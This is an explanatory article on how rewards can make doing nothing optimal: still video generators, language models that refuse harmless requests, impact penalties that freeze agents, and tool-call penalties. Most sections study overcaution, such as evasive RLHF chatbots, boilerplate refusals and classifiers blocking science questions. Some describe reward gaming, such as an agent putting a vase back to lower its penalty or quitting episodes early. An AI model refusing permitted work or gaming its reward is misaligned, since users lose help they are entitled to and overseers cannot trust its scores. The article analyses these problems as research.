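Average flow can miss a stutter entirely. If a ball moves 3 pixels per frame, the flow at the ball is 3, 3, 3, 3. In the hold-2 copy it is 0, 6, 0, 6, and the average is still 3. Averaging over the whole image also hides small objects, since an object that fills 1% of the frame and moves 10 pixels adds only 0.1 to the average. And a slow camera movement across a frozen scene produces flow everywhere. For a push at one point, Xu and colleagues deal with the last two problems by measuring only the region near the force and subtracting the typical background flow.

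An average over many clips can also hide a minority that don't move. If 90 clips have a flow of 2.4 and ten are frozen, the average is 2.16, similar to the values in the *PhysForce* tests. Measures that count moving clips avoid this problem. The dynamic degree in VBench, a widely used set of video measures, uses optical flow to classify each clip as moving or static and reports the share that move. The second column of the *PhysForce* results is a similar count. But a generator could lose half of its motion without changing such a count, as long as every clip stayed above the threshold.

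Neither kind of measure shows whether the motion is appropriate. Before any training on forces, Xu and colleagues' starting generator produced motion above the threshold in 61% of test clips. The average cosine similarity between the direction of that motion and the direction of the force was 0.01, so the two were essentially unrelated.

Motion smoothness is a poor check for lost motion. VBench measures it by predicting each frame from its neighbours and calculating the error, which should be smallest when nothing moves. Xu and colleagues compared four methods on unfamiliar scenes. The method with the least motion (0.206 pixels per frame) had the highest smoothness score, 0.997. Their own method had twelve times as much motion and scored 0.996.

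Comparing the generated video with a real or simulated video of the same event is stricter. If something should move and nothing does, the overlap between the moving regions in the two videos is zero. In the *PhysForce* tests that had such references, the version trained without real videos had an overlap of 0.488, compared with 0.727 for the full method. But this method needs a reference clip for every test, and using only one penalizes other plausible outcomes, such as a domino that falls a moment later.

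## Refusing everything as the safest answer

A still clip avoids errors of motion by leaving out the motion, and a language model can avoid harmful content by leaving out the answer. Suppose a classifier gives each reply $y$ a harmfulness score $M(y)$ between 0 and 1, and training maximizes

$$r_s(y) = 1 - M(y)$$

"I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" contains nothing harmful, so it scores about 1 whatever the request, and no reply can score above 1. Always refusing is therefore an inert optimum, even for a more skilled model. A useful answer can at best tie, and in practice it may score slightly lower. Good advice about an overdose, for example, has to name drugs and doses, which a classifier may penalize.

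Developers can add harmless requests to training and reward the model for answering them well. Refusing everything then no longer maximizes the reward, if the model can tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Suppose a good answer to a harmless request earns 1 point, an answer to a harmful one loses 9, and a refusal earns 0. By the same break-even calculation as for silence on factual questions, the model should refuse any request it considers more than 10% likely to be harmful. If it gives every question about poisons a 20% chance of being harmful, it maximizes its score by refusing all of them, including those from worried parents. A model that could better tell which requests were harmful would show less of this over-refusal under the same rewards.

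### Raters who preferred evasion

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., April 2022) describes an early case of this problem at Anthropic, which had trained a chatbot on two kinds of human comparisons. Some raters looked for the more helpful reply to an ordinary request, and others tried to provoke the model into harmful replies. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

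The researchers attribute this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Replying "I can't answer that" to the hostile prompts was probably enough to score very well on them. To learn this, the model only has to recognize such prompts, which is easier than learning to be helpful.

*Constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues published that December, adds that the raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The earlier model could even get stuck after one objectionable question and stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The new method replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's own, in two stages:

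1. The model answers a harmful prompt, criticizes its answer in light of a written principle and revises it. The developers fine-tune the model on the revisions.
2. The fine-tuned model produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the better of each pair according to a principle. These choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

The researchers wanted an assistant that explains its objection to a harmful request instead of evading it, so they told the human raters comparing the resulting models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. A refusal with reasons then scored higher than a bare refusal. But replies that give reasons can still be nearly the same for every prompt. With too much training, the models began adding boilerplate to most of their answers to hostile prompts, such as telling users that they were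 "valid, valued, and cared for".

### Putting a price on refusal

Later methods measure helpfulness and harm separately and specify how much of one to give up for the other. In *Safe RLHF*, which Dai, Pan and colleagues published in 2023, raters judge the two qualities independently. One set of judgements trains a reward model $R$ for helpfulness. The other trains a cost model $C$, which also learns from labels of each reply as safe or unsafe, so that its zero point has a meaning: harmful replies should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. Training then solves a constrained problem:

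$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The number $d$ sets how strict the constraint is. To solve the problem, the researchers use a Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$\min_\pi\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big\{ -\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] + d) \big\}$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier $\lambda$. While the average cost is above the limit set by the constraint, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. Once the average cost drops below that limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

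An example shows how this prices a refusal. Let half of the requests be harmful, with these scores:

| Reply | Helpfulness $R$ | Cost $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a harmless request | 3 | −1 |
| Answer to a harmful request | 3 | 4 |
| Refusal of either | 0 | −3 |

For a given $\lambda$, the policy gives the reply with the higher $R - \lambda C$. It refuses harmful requests if $\lambda$ is above 0.43 and harmless ones if $\lambda$ is above 1.5, so any value in between produces the right behaviour, with an average cost of −2. A developer who fixed $\lambda$ at 2 would get a model that refuses everything.

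Even when $\lambda$ adjusts, someone must still choose $d$ carefully, because the result depends on it. At $d = 2$, the best policy refuses exactly the harmful requests. At $d = 2.5$, it must also refuse half of the harmless ones, and at $d = 3$, only constant refusal meets the constraint. At $d = 0$, the constraint is too loose. It applies to the average, so the low costs of safe replies can offset the high costs of harmful ones, and the best policy answers 57% of the harmful requests. The scores in this example are invented. In the real experiments, the share of harmful replies to the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training, while ratings of helpfulness rose.

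OpenAI tried to specify the desired reply in more detail. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) first sorts requests by whether the model should refuse briefly, refuse sympathetically or answer. A language model then checks each reply against simple statements, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply judges the user". The reward adds a weighted sum of these checks to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. A refusal therefore scores well when the request calls for one and badly when the model should answer.

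"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" summarizes performance as the harmonic mean of two rates: how often the model avoided unsafe replies and how often it avoided over-refusal. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its harmonic mean is 0. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety judgements.

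This approach still starts by deciding whether a request deserves a refusal. That decision is hard when the same question could come from a student or a saboteur. In August 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe completions, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes. The reward grades the finished answer by multiplying a safety score $s$ by a helpfulness score $h$, each between 0 and 1:

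$$r = s \cdot h$$

For a question about a hazardous chemical, full instructions for misuse might have $h = 1$ but $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe but not very helpful, so it might have $s = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains safe storage and withholds the dangerous details might earn 0.6. Helpfulness here includes explaining a refusal and pointing to a safe alternative, so even a clearly harmful request has better replies than a stock refusal. OpenAI found that this training made the model both safer and more helpful on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. However, because the reward is a product, a bare refusal with $h = 0$ would tie with the most dangerous answer, and a group containing only those two kinds of reply would not train the model to prefer the refusal.

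### Tests for over-refusal

A model that refuses everything would get the top score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so researchers have also built sets of safe requests that look harmful. XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 safe prompts of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about how to kill a Python process, which is a running computer program. XSTest also has 200 unsafe counterparts, so a model can't do well on the whole set by always answering or always refusing. A version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright when used with its original system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation.

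OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound alarming, then used several other models to filter out any that remained harmful. This gave 80,000 prompts, including about 1,300 that many strong models refuse. Across the models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9. This suggests that the models differed more in their general readiness to refuse than in their ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

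Among later test sets, FORTRESS includes harmless questions on topics close to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and CoCoNot tests a wider range of reasons for not complying. All of these sets mainly count refusals, so a vague or useless answer can pass as compliance.

### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that letting a model reason before it answers often doesn't reduce over-refusal, though it should if over-refusal comes from uncertainty about what a request means. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and scored both the reasoning and the answers for harmfulness. The reasoning mostly stayed safe throughout, and when it did become harmful, the answer tended to as well. They call reasoning that stays safe throughout a rubber stamp, because it never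 examines the unsafe reading of a request before rejecting it.

Their remedy rewards the two parts for opposite things. Write $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer. On a harmful prompt the rewards are

$$r_h(z) = \min\big(M(z),\, 0.3\big), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - M(y)$$

where $M$ is the highest category score from a moderation classifier. The reasoning earns more for exploring a harmful interpretation, up to a cap of 0.3, and the answer earns more for being safe. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a general reward model's score and a judgement by another language model of whether the reply was a refusal.

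A stock refusal still gets the highest answer reward on every harmful prompt, so Kim and Kumar mixed in harmless prompts to prevent a collapse into strict refusals. Their training data had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and one-tenth of the harmless ones came from OR-Bench. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with eight outputs per prompt, and tried three ways of applying the rewards.

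In the first, every token of an output received the sum $r_h + r_s$. Answers soon became about as safe as they could be, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts. This happened because, when all eight answers are equally safe, $r_s$ cancels out of the advantage formula and only differences in the reasoning drive the update.

In the second, they left out outputs whose answers already had the maximum safety score. The reasoning then became less harmful, even though its reward favored the opposite. Safe answers and safe reasoning went together in the starting model, so training on the remaining outputs made both safer.

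The third version worked. It gave reasoning tokens an advantage based only on $r_h$ and answer tokens one based only on $r_s$, each computed with its own mean and standard deviation. The harmfulness of the reasoning rose and then levelled off, while the answers stayed safe. The researchers trained four models this way and averaged their weights to produce the final model, SEAR-1.5B.

To compare models, they combined safety under two automated attacks with the share of harmless prompts answered in XSTest, FORTRESS and FalseReject, another over-refusal set:

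| Training | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Reward for a safe answer only | 0.892 |
| Summed rewards on every token | 0.910 |
| Separate rewards (SEAR-1.5B) | 0.930 |
| TARS-7B, a larger model from earlier work | 0.909 |

The first three models had the same starting point, data and weight averaging, so comparing them isolates the effect of the rewards fairly well. But the combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the squared safety and compliance rates. A model that refused everything would have a safety of 1 and a compliance of 0, and would still score $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$. The whole gain over the answer-only reward is 0.038. The method also trains a model to write out harmful plans before refusing, which would be a drawback wherever users can read the reasoning.

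### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

In the cases so far, a model refuses too much because refusals score well. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied supervised fine-tuning, where each training prompt comes with the desired reply. Refusing a harmless prompt then increases the loss, so it is never the best-scoring response, and they ask why models still do it.

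A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the log-odds of refusing be

$$-3 + a\,u + b\,v$$

where $u$ is 1 if the request sounds dangerous and $v$ is 1 if it is harmful. Both weights start at 0, so the model refuses 5% of all requests. A harmful request has $u = v = 1$, and each training step on it raises $a$ and $b$ equally. By the time both reach 3, the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, but also 50% of harmless ones that sound dangerous. Weights of $a = 0$ and $b = 6$ would fit the harmful requests just as well and leave the refusal rate for the others at 5%. Training doesn't find them from harmful examples alone, because those examples never separate the two features.

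Chen and colleagues give a general condition for this effect. For a harmless prompt $x$, they define the model's preference for refusing as

$$m = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid x)$$

Let $g_R$ and $g_A$ be the gradients of the training loss with a refusal and with a helpful answer as the target. Since $m$ is the loss for the answer minus the loss for the refusal, its gradient is $g_A - g_R$. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient from harmful prompts, a small step of size $\eta$ along $-\bar g$ changes the preference by

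$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_R - g_A,\; \bar g\rangle$$

The preference for refusing, $m$, rises whenever the gradient from harmful prompts has a larger inner product with $g_R$ than with $g_A$. The difference between these inner products is the sum of a part $A$, which comes from the few directions that dominate the harmful gradients, and a remainder $R$. If $A > |R|$ and the step is small enough, $m$ provably increases.

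The proof is conditional, so whether it applies depends on measurements. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, gradients from harmful prompts were very similar to one another, as one might expect when their targets are all refusals. They also resembled $g_R$ more than $g_A$ on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. But the proof covers only the step caused by harmful prompts. Harmless examples in the same training set have the opposite effect, and the proof doesn't show which effect is larger. Chen and colleagues describe their condition as sufficient and do not claim that it is the only cause of over-refusal.

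Their experiments help to settle how large the effect is. They fine-tuned three models on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, all with suitable replies. Their own method, GOAL, makes two changes. It removes from the gradient of each dangerous-sounding harmless example the part that lies in the main refusal directions:

$$\tilde g_A = g_A - P g_A$$

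where $P$ projects onto ten such directions. It also adds a contrastive loss that pushes the model's internal vectors for harmful and dangerous-sounding harmless prompts apart. The gradients from harmful prompts keep their full strength. The following table gives the share of prompts that each model answered in the hard part of OR-Bench:

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
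| Gemma-7B-it | 62.3% | 58.1% | 70.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26.5% | 66.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 20.0% | 59.0% | 73.0% |

For Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning made over-refusal worse on this set, even though the training data included correct answers to 50 prompts from it. The theory predicts this kind of spread, but it was the exception. Across the three models and five over-refusal sets, ordinary fine-tuning increased compliance in 13 of 15 comparisons, and the other decrease was under one percentage point. Training on harmful prompts can therefore make a model refuse harmless ones, but 100 well-chosen harmless examples usually outweighed this effect.

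GOAL had the best or joint-best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, and its safety scores were close to or above those of ordinary fine-tuning. On the hard prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 72.0% with the projection alone and 69.0% with the contrastive loss alone, so each contributed. The models tested are old and have at most 13 billion parameters, and the same language model judged both refusals and safety.

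The choice of harmless examples also matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts refusal triggers, the features of harmful training prompts that come to set off refusals. The harmless requests that a model rejected were closer to these triggers in its internal representations than the ones it accepted. Using the triggers as harmless training examples reduced over-refusal, but in one Llama 2 experiment, adding general instructions from the Alpaca dataset sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. In the two-weight model, only harmless examples that sound dangerous ($u = 1$) lower $a$, the weight that causes over-refusal, because the others have $u = v = 0$.

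### Abstaining on factual questions

A model can also decline because it doesn't know the answer, but the usual reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, encourages it to guess instead, as do benchmarks with the same scoring. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao showed that such training could cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Making unanswerable mathematics problems 10% of the training data restored much of the refusal behaviour, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. *AbstentionBench*, another 2025 study, found that fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at abstaining when they should.

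A three-way reward separates abstaining from being wrong. *TruthRL*, by Wei, Yang and colleagues in 2025, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, and trains with GRPO. Consider a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two errors:

| Reply | Advantage, 1/0 reward | Advantage, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Abstains | −0.58 | +0.30 |
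| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 |

The first reward discourages abstaining and errors equally. The second makes abstaining more likely in this group, though it encourages a correct answer more strongly. If the group had two correct answers, one abstention and one error, the second reward would give abstaining an advantage of −0.30, so it encourages abstaining only when the model usually fails.

On four sets of questions, *TruthRL* reduced false answers by 28.9% compared with the 1/0 reward and raised a measure of truthfulness by 21.1%. That measure subtracts the rate of wrong answers from the rate of correct ones, so a model that always abstains would score 0. The reward for abstaining is also 0, and answering earns more on average only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

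Released models don't all move toward more caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

### What current models refuse

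The same document, from September 2026, gives refusal rates for requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. In the table, "safe replies" are replies to harmful requests that did not help with the harm. The API rates are for the model without a system prompt, and the rates for claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, are for the model with one.

| Model | Safe replies, API | Safe replies, claude.ai | Benign requests refused, API | Benign requests refused, claude.ai |
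|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt made every model safer but also more likely to refuse. The trade-off was good for Fable 5.1, whose safe replies rose by 4.86 percentage points while over-refusal rose by 0.34 points. A model with a 0% over-refusal rate can't show further improvement on this test, but it might still over-refuse harder borderline requests. Anthropic reports that on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but over-refuses more.

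These figures leave out the separate classifiers that screen requests to Fable 5.1 in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic expects these classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses. It says they produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news report on outside tests, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5's safeguards sent about 8% of its tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these were science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. A model can therefore show almost no over-refusal in its developer's tests while the product built on it refuses nearly all questions on some subjects.

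### Is refusal a safe default?

The argument for refusing when in doubt is that a user who is wrongly refused can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but help with a weapon can't be taken back. Caution can also be the condition for releasing a model at all, as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues about Fable 5 in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*. If its classifiers send about 5% of a user's requests to the weaker Opus, he says, the realistic alternative is getting Opus every time. He still wants Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and then 0.1%, because the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

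If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a classifier blocks 5% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful request it could catch. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for nerve agent recipes. For questions about medication or securing one's own network, the 50 people include patients and defenders, and refusing them can harm people too, though that harm is harder to count.

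Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, says that in most cases "failing to be helpful is costly", even if it is sometimes worth it. It also lists a few things Claude must never do, and notes that Claude can always obey all of these prohibitions at once by refusing. Under the prohibitions alone, refusing everything would be optimal, so the reasons to answer have to come from the rest of the document. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists harm minimization as one of five values but makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, so a refusal needs a justification there too. It is harder to say whether an agent is safe when it takes no action, because tasks can go wrong while it waits.

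Both developers treat the right amount of caution as dependent on the case. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a model trained so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This fits the break-even calculation, in which a higher chance of harm justifies refusing more. It also moves the risk of error from judging the request to judging the person, so a security researcher flagged by mistake would lose help with legitimate work.

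## Agents that score well by not acting

An agent that controls a robot or edits a company's records can do damage that a bad answer could not, so researchers have looked for rewards that make agents careful. One common approach penalizes the agent for the changes it makes to the world. An agent that changes nothing then receives no penalty, even if it hasn't done its task.

### Penalties for changing the world

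Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room and a vase stands in its way. If the reward counts only the box, the robot has no reason to walk around the vase, and nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty from the task reward:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

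Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance matters. The penalty should outweigh the few steps the robot saves by walking through the vase, but it should not stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. If the customer ate the sushi, the world would change irreversibly, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

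The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer gains by interfering. But if the agent's task is to take a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks, an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent can lower the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

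The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty for each change applies once, when the agent makes it. To detect delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the method also compares how the two states would develop if the agent did nothing from then on.

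The deviation measure matters too. A measure that asks only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all $N$ possible states:

$$d_{\text{reach}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; R(s', x) - R(s, x)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the baseline state. $R(s, x)$ is 1 if the agent can certainly get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach. Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with $M$ possible reward functions and compares how well the agent could do on each:

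$$d_{\text{utility}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{r} \big|V_r(s) - V_r(s')\big|$$

Here $V_r(s)$ is the highest value of $r$ the agent could obtain from state $s$. This measure takes an absolute value, so it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues combined each measure with the stepwise baseline in small gridworlds, and both avoided the faults described above.

### How a larger penalty stops the robot

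The deviation is never negative, and it is zero when the agent's state matches the baseline state. In a deterministic world, an agent that does nothing is always in the baseline state under either inaction baseline, so its penalty is zero by design. Under the starting-state baseline, it may still be penalized, because the world can change by itself.

Let $G(\pi)$ be the task reward that a policy earns beyond what an idle agent gets, and let $D(\pi)$ be its total deviation. Doing nothing is an inert optimum if $G(\pi) \le \beta D(\pi)$ for every policy. If every useful policy causes some deviation, this holds once the penalty weight $\beta$ reaches the largest value of $G/D$. No $\beta$ is large enough if some policy can finish the task without deviation.

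For example, a robot might move on a grid four squares wide and two high, with a wall in the lower left corner. From left to right, the top row holds the robot, vase A, vase B and the goal. The robot breaks a vase by stepping onto its square. It has to break vase A to reach the goal, but it can avoid vase B by going through the bottom row. It earns 10 points when it first reaches the goal. It loses 1 point per move but loses none for waiting.

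There are 14 possible situations: one with both vases whole and the robot still in its first square, six with only A broken, and seven with both broken. The robot can reach all 14 from the start, 13 after breaking A, and seven after also breaking B. Undiscounted relative reachability with the stepwise baseline therefore gives a penalty of 1/14 for breaking A and 6/14 for then breaking B.

| Policy | Task reward | Total deviation | Best policy when |
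|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight, breaking both vases | 7 | 7/14 | $\beta < 4.7$ |
| Take the detour, breaking only A | 5 | 1/14 | $4.7 < \beta < 70$ |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | $\beta > 70$ |

With the ordinary inaction baseline, the robot would incur the penalty for a broken vase again at every later step. Since waiting carries no penalty, its best plan would be to wait and set off just in time to reach the goal before the episode ends. If $\beta$ were above 14, it would not move at all.

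### The inaction incentive

The useful range of $\beta$ in this example is wide because crossing the room disturbs almost nothing except the vases. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that in many real environments there is no such range. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The penalty depends on how the world differs from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing.
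2. Many environments are chaotic, so even an ordinary action such as moving leads to a very different state.
3. An agent that predicts the consequences of its actions in detail will foresee these differences.
4. Ordinary actions therefore carry large penalties, even when they do no harm.
5. The penalty cannot tell harmful changes from neutral ones.
6. A large $\beta$ therefore makes the agent stand still, and a $\beta$ small enough to let it act may be too small to prevent harm.

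This can happen in the gridworld. Suppose that leaving the first square causes harmless changes that add 2 to the total deviation on either route. The robot then goes straight through both vases if $\beta$ is below 2.8 and stands still if $\beta$ is higher. No value of $\beta$ makes the careful detour the best policy once the extra deviation exceeds 1.

One reply is to describe the world more coarsely, so that the agent ignores the positions of individual air molecules. Lindner and colleagues answer that chaotic effects can also appear in coarse features such as the weather, and that an advanced agent may do better by refining its own description of the world. They accept that a large penalty is harmless when only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have unpredictable effects.

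A better deviation measure would challenge the first and fifth premises. Relative reachability and attainable utility compare what the agent could still do, and a change in the clouds does not stop anyone from putting flowers in a vase. But relative reachability weights every state equally, so if the states include cloud positions, those count as much as the vase. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a good measure needs a notion of which effects are valuable or harmful, which is part of what the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

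*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding the agent for remaining able to carry out later tasks. Each task is to reach some goal state. In a deterministic world, if the agent could reach the goal in $n$ steps from its current state and in $n'$ steps from the inaction baseline, the task adds $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$ to the reward, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. If the baseline is six steps from the goal, an agent that is also six steps away gets the full amount, $\gamma^6$. An agent eight steps away gets less, and an agent four steps away gets no extra credit.

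The cap removes any reason to interfere with the sushi, but doing nothing still maximizes this part of the reward, as the researchers prove for deterministic worlds. To prevent idleness, they choose the highest $\beta$ at which the agent still completes its task. In the original gridworld, this rule would set $\beta$ just under 70, and the robot would be careful. With the extra deviation of 2, it would set $\beta$ just under 2.8, and the robot would break both vases. The rule keeps the agent from doing nothing, but it can't make the agent careful if no value of $\beta$ allows it to be careful and still complete its task.

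Doing nothing can also be unsafe. If a driver hands control of a moving car on a motorway to an agent that takes no action, the agent will probably crash and receive no penalty for it. Krakovna and colleagues treat the baseline as a description of what happens by default, which need not be good. On that view, the side-effect term covers only harm the agent causes, and the task reward has to cover harm the agent fails to prevent.

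### Rewards that lengthen or shorten an episode

An agent can also idle because of a constant added to the reward at every step. Suppose it earns $c$ per step until the episode ends, with rewards discounted by $\gamma$. Staying forever is worth

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, staying forever gives a return of 10. If reaching the goal ends the episode with a reward of 5, the agent does better by waiting beside the goal forever. With $c = -0.1$, staying forever gives a return of $-10$, so an agent that can't find the goal does better by ending the episode some other way, even by driving off a cliff for a penalty of 5.

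Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out this bias in 2018 in imitation learning, where a network estimates the probability $D$ that behaviour came from an expert. Some methods use $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, which is always positive, and others use $\log D$, which is always negative. Before the network is trained, $D$ is about 0.5, so the agent gets +0.69 or −0.69 per step whatever it does. The positive reward therefore favours long episodes, and the negative reward favours short ones. To correct this, they learned a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, which earlier implementations had in effect assumed to be zero.

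A penalty on every step encourages an agent to finish because it also applies while the agent is idle. If only actions are penalized, as in the mountain-car task, the agent can wait without penalty. But if the agent can quit, even a penalty on every step may favour quitting. An attempt that takes 20 steps, with a penalty of 0.01 each, and succeeds 5% of the time for a reward of 1 has an expected return of $0.05 - 0.20 = -0.15$, while quitting after one step has a return of $-0.01$.

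### Robots that stay where they are

Designers of robot rewards often subtract points for energy use and collisions. Suppose a robot gains 10 points for success, loses 1 for the energy used on each trip and loses 5 for a collision. A beginner that succeeds 5% of the time and collides 30% of the time averages $0.5 - 1 - 1.5 = -2$ points per trip, so it does better to stand still. Once it succeeds 90% of the time and collides 2% of the time, it averages 7.9. As with silence on factual questions, doing nothing is no longer the best choice once the agent is skilled, but a robot that has stopped moving cannot practise to gain that skill.

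In Hopper, a standard simulated task, a one-legged robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright. It also gains points for forward speed and loses a few for motor effort. The do-nothing baseline is about 1,000 points, which the robot earns by balancing on the spot for a full episode of 1,000 steps. A robot that hops well earns several times as much, but a clumsy one falls early, which ends the episode with far fewer points than balancing.

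A robot can also freeze without any learning, because of how it predicts people's movements. Trautman and Krause described this freezing-robot problem in 2010. As the robot plans a route through a crowd, it predicts each person's path separately, and those predictions become less certain further into the future. In a dense crowd, the planner soon rates every route as too dangerous, so it stops the robot or sends it on needless detours.

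If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of blocking a gap, the robot has a 65% chance of finding it blocked. But people make room for one another. If each person who would have been in the way steps aside nine times out of ten, the risk falls to about 10%. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly. This can get the robot moving again without lowering the penalty for a collision, because the predicted risk was too high.

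### Penalties for using tools

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Each call takes time and often money, so developers may subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and a model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time after two searches and 20% of the time from memory. With a penalty of 0.1 per search, searching gives an average reward of $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$, while answering from memory gives 0.2. To maximize its reward, the model should stop searching, even though its answers will get worse.

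In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that strong penalties early in training may teach models to avoid tools before they learn when tools help. They did not measure this effect, though they did find that overly large penalties lowered accuracy. They set out to solve the opposite problem, which is that agents trained only on success call tools even for simple arithmetic.

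Their method makes the penalty depend on how hard the question is. In each group of 16 attempts, at least two must do without tools. If $\delta$ is the share of attempts that fail, an attempt with reward $R$ and $c$ tool calls receives

$$\tilde R = \big[\delta + (1-\delta)\,e^{-k(c - c_{\min})}\big]\,R$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. Take a correct answer that used two more calls than necessary, with $k = 1$. If 14 of the 16 attempts succeeded, it keeps 24% of its reward. If only two succeeded, it keeps 89%. Because the penalty multiplies the reward instead of being subtracted from it, a wrong answer that earns 0 still earns 0 however few tools it used.

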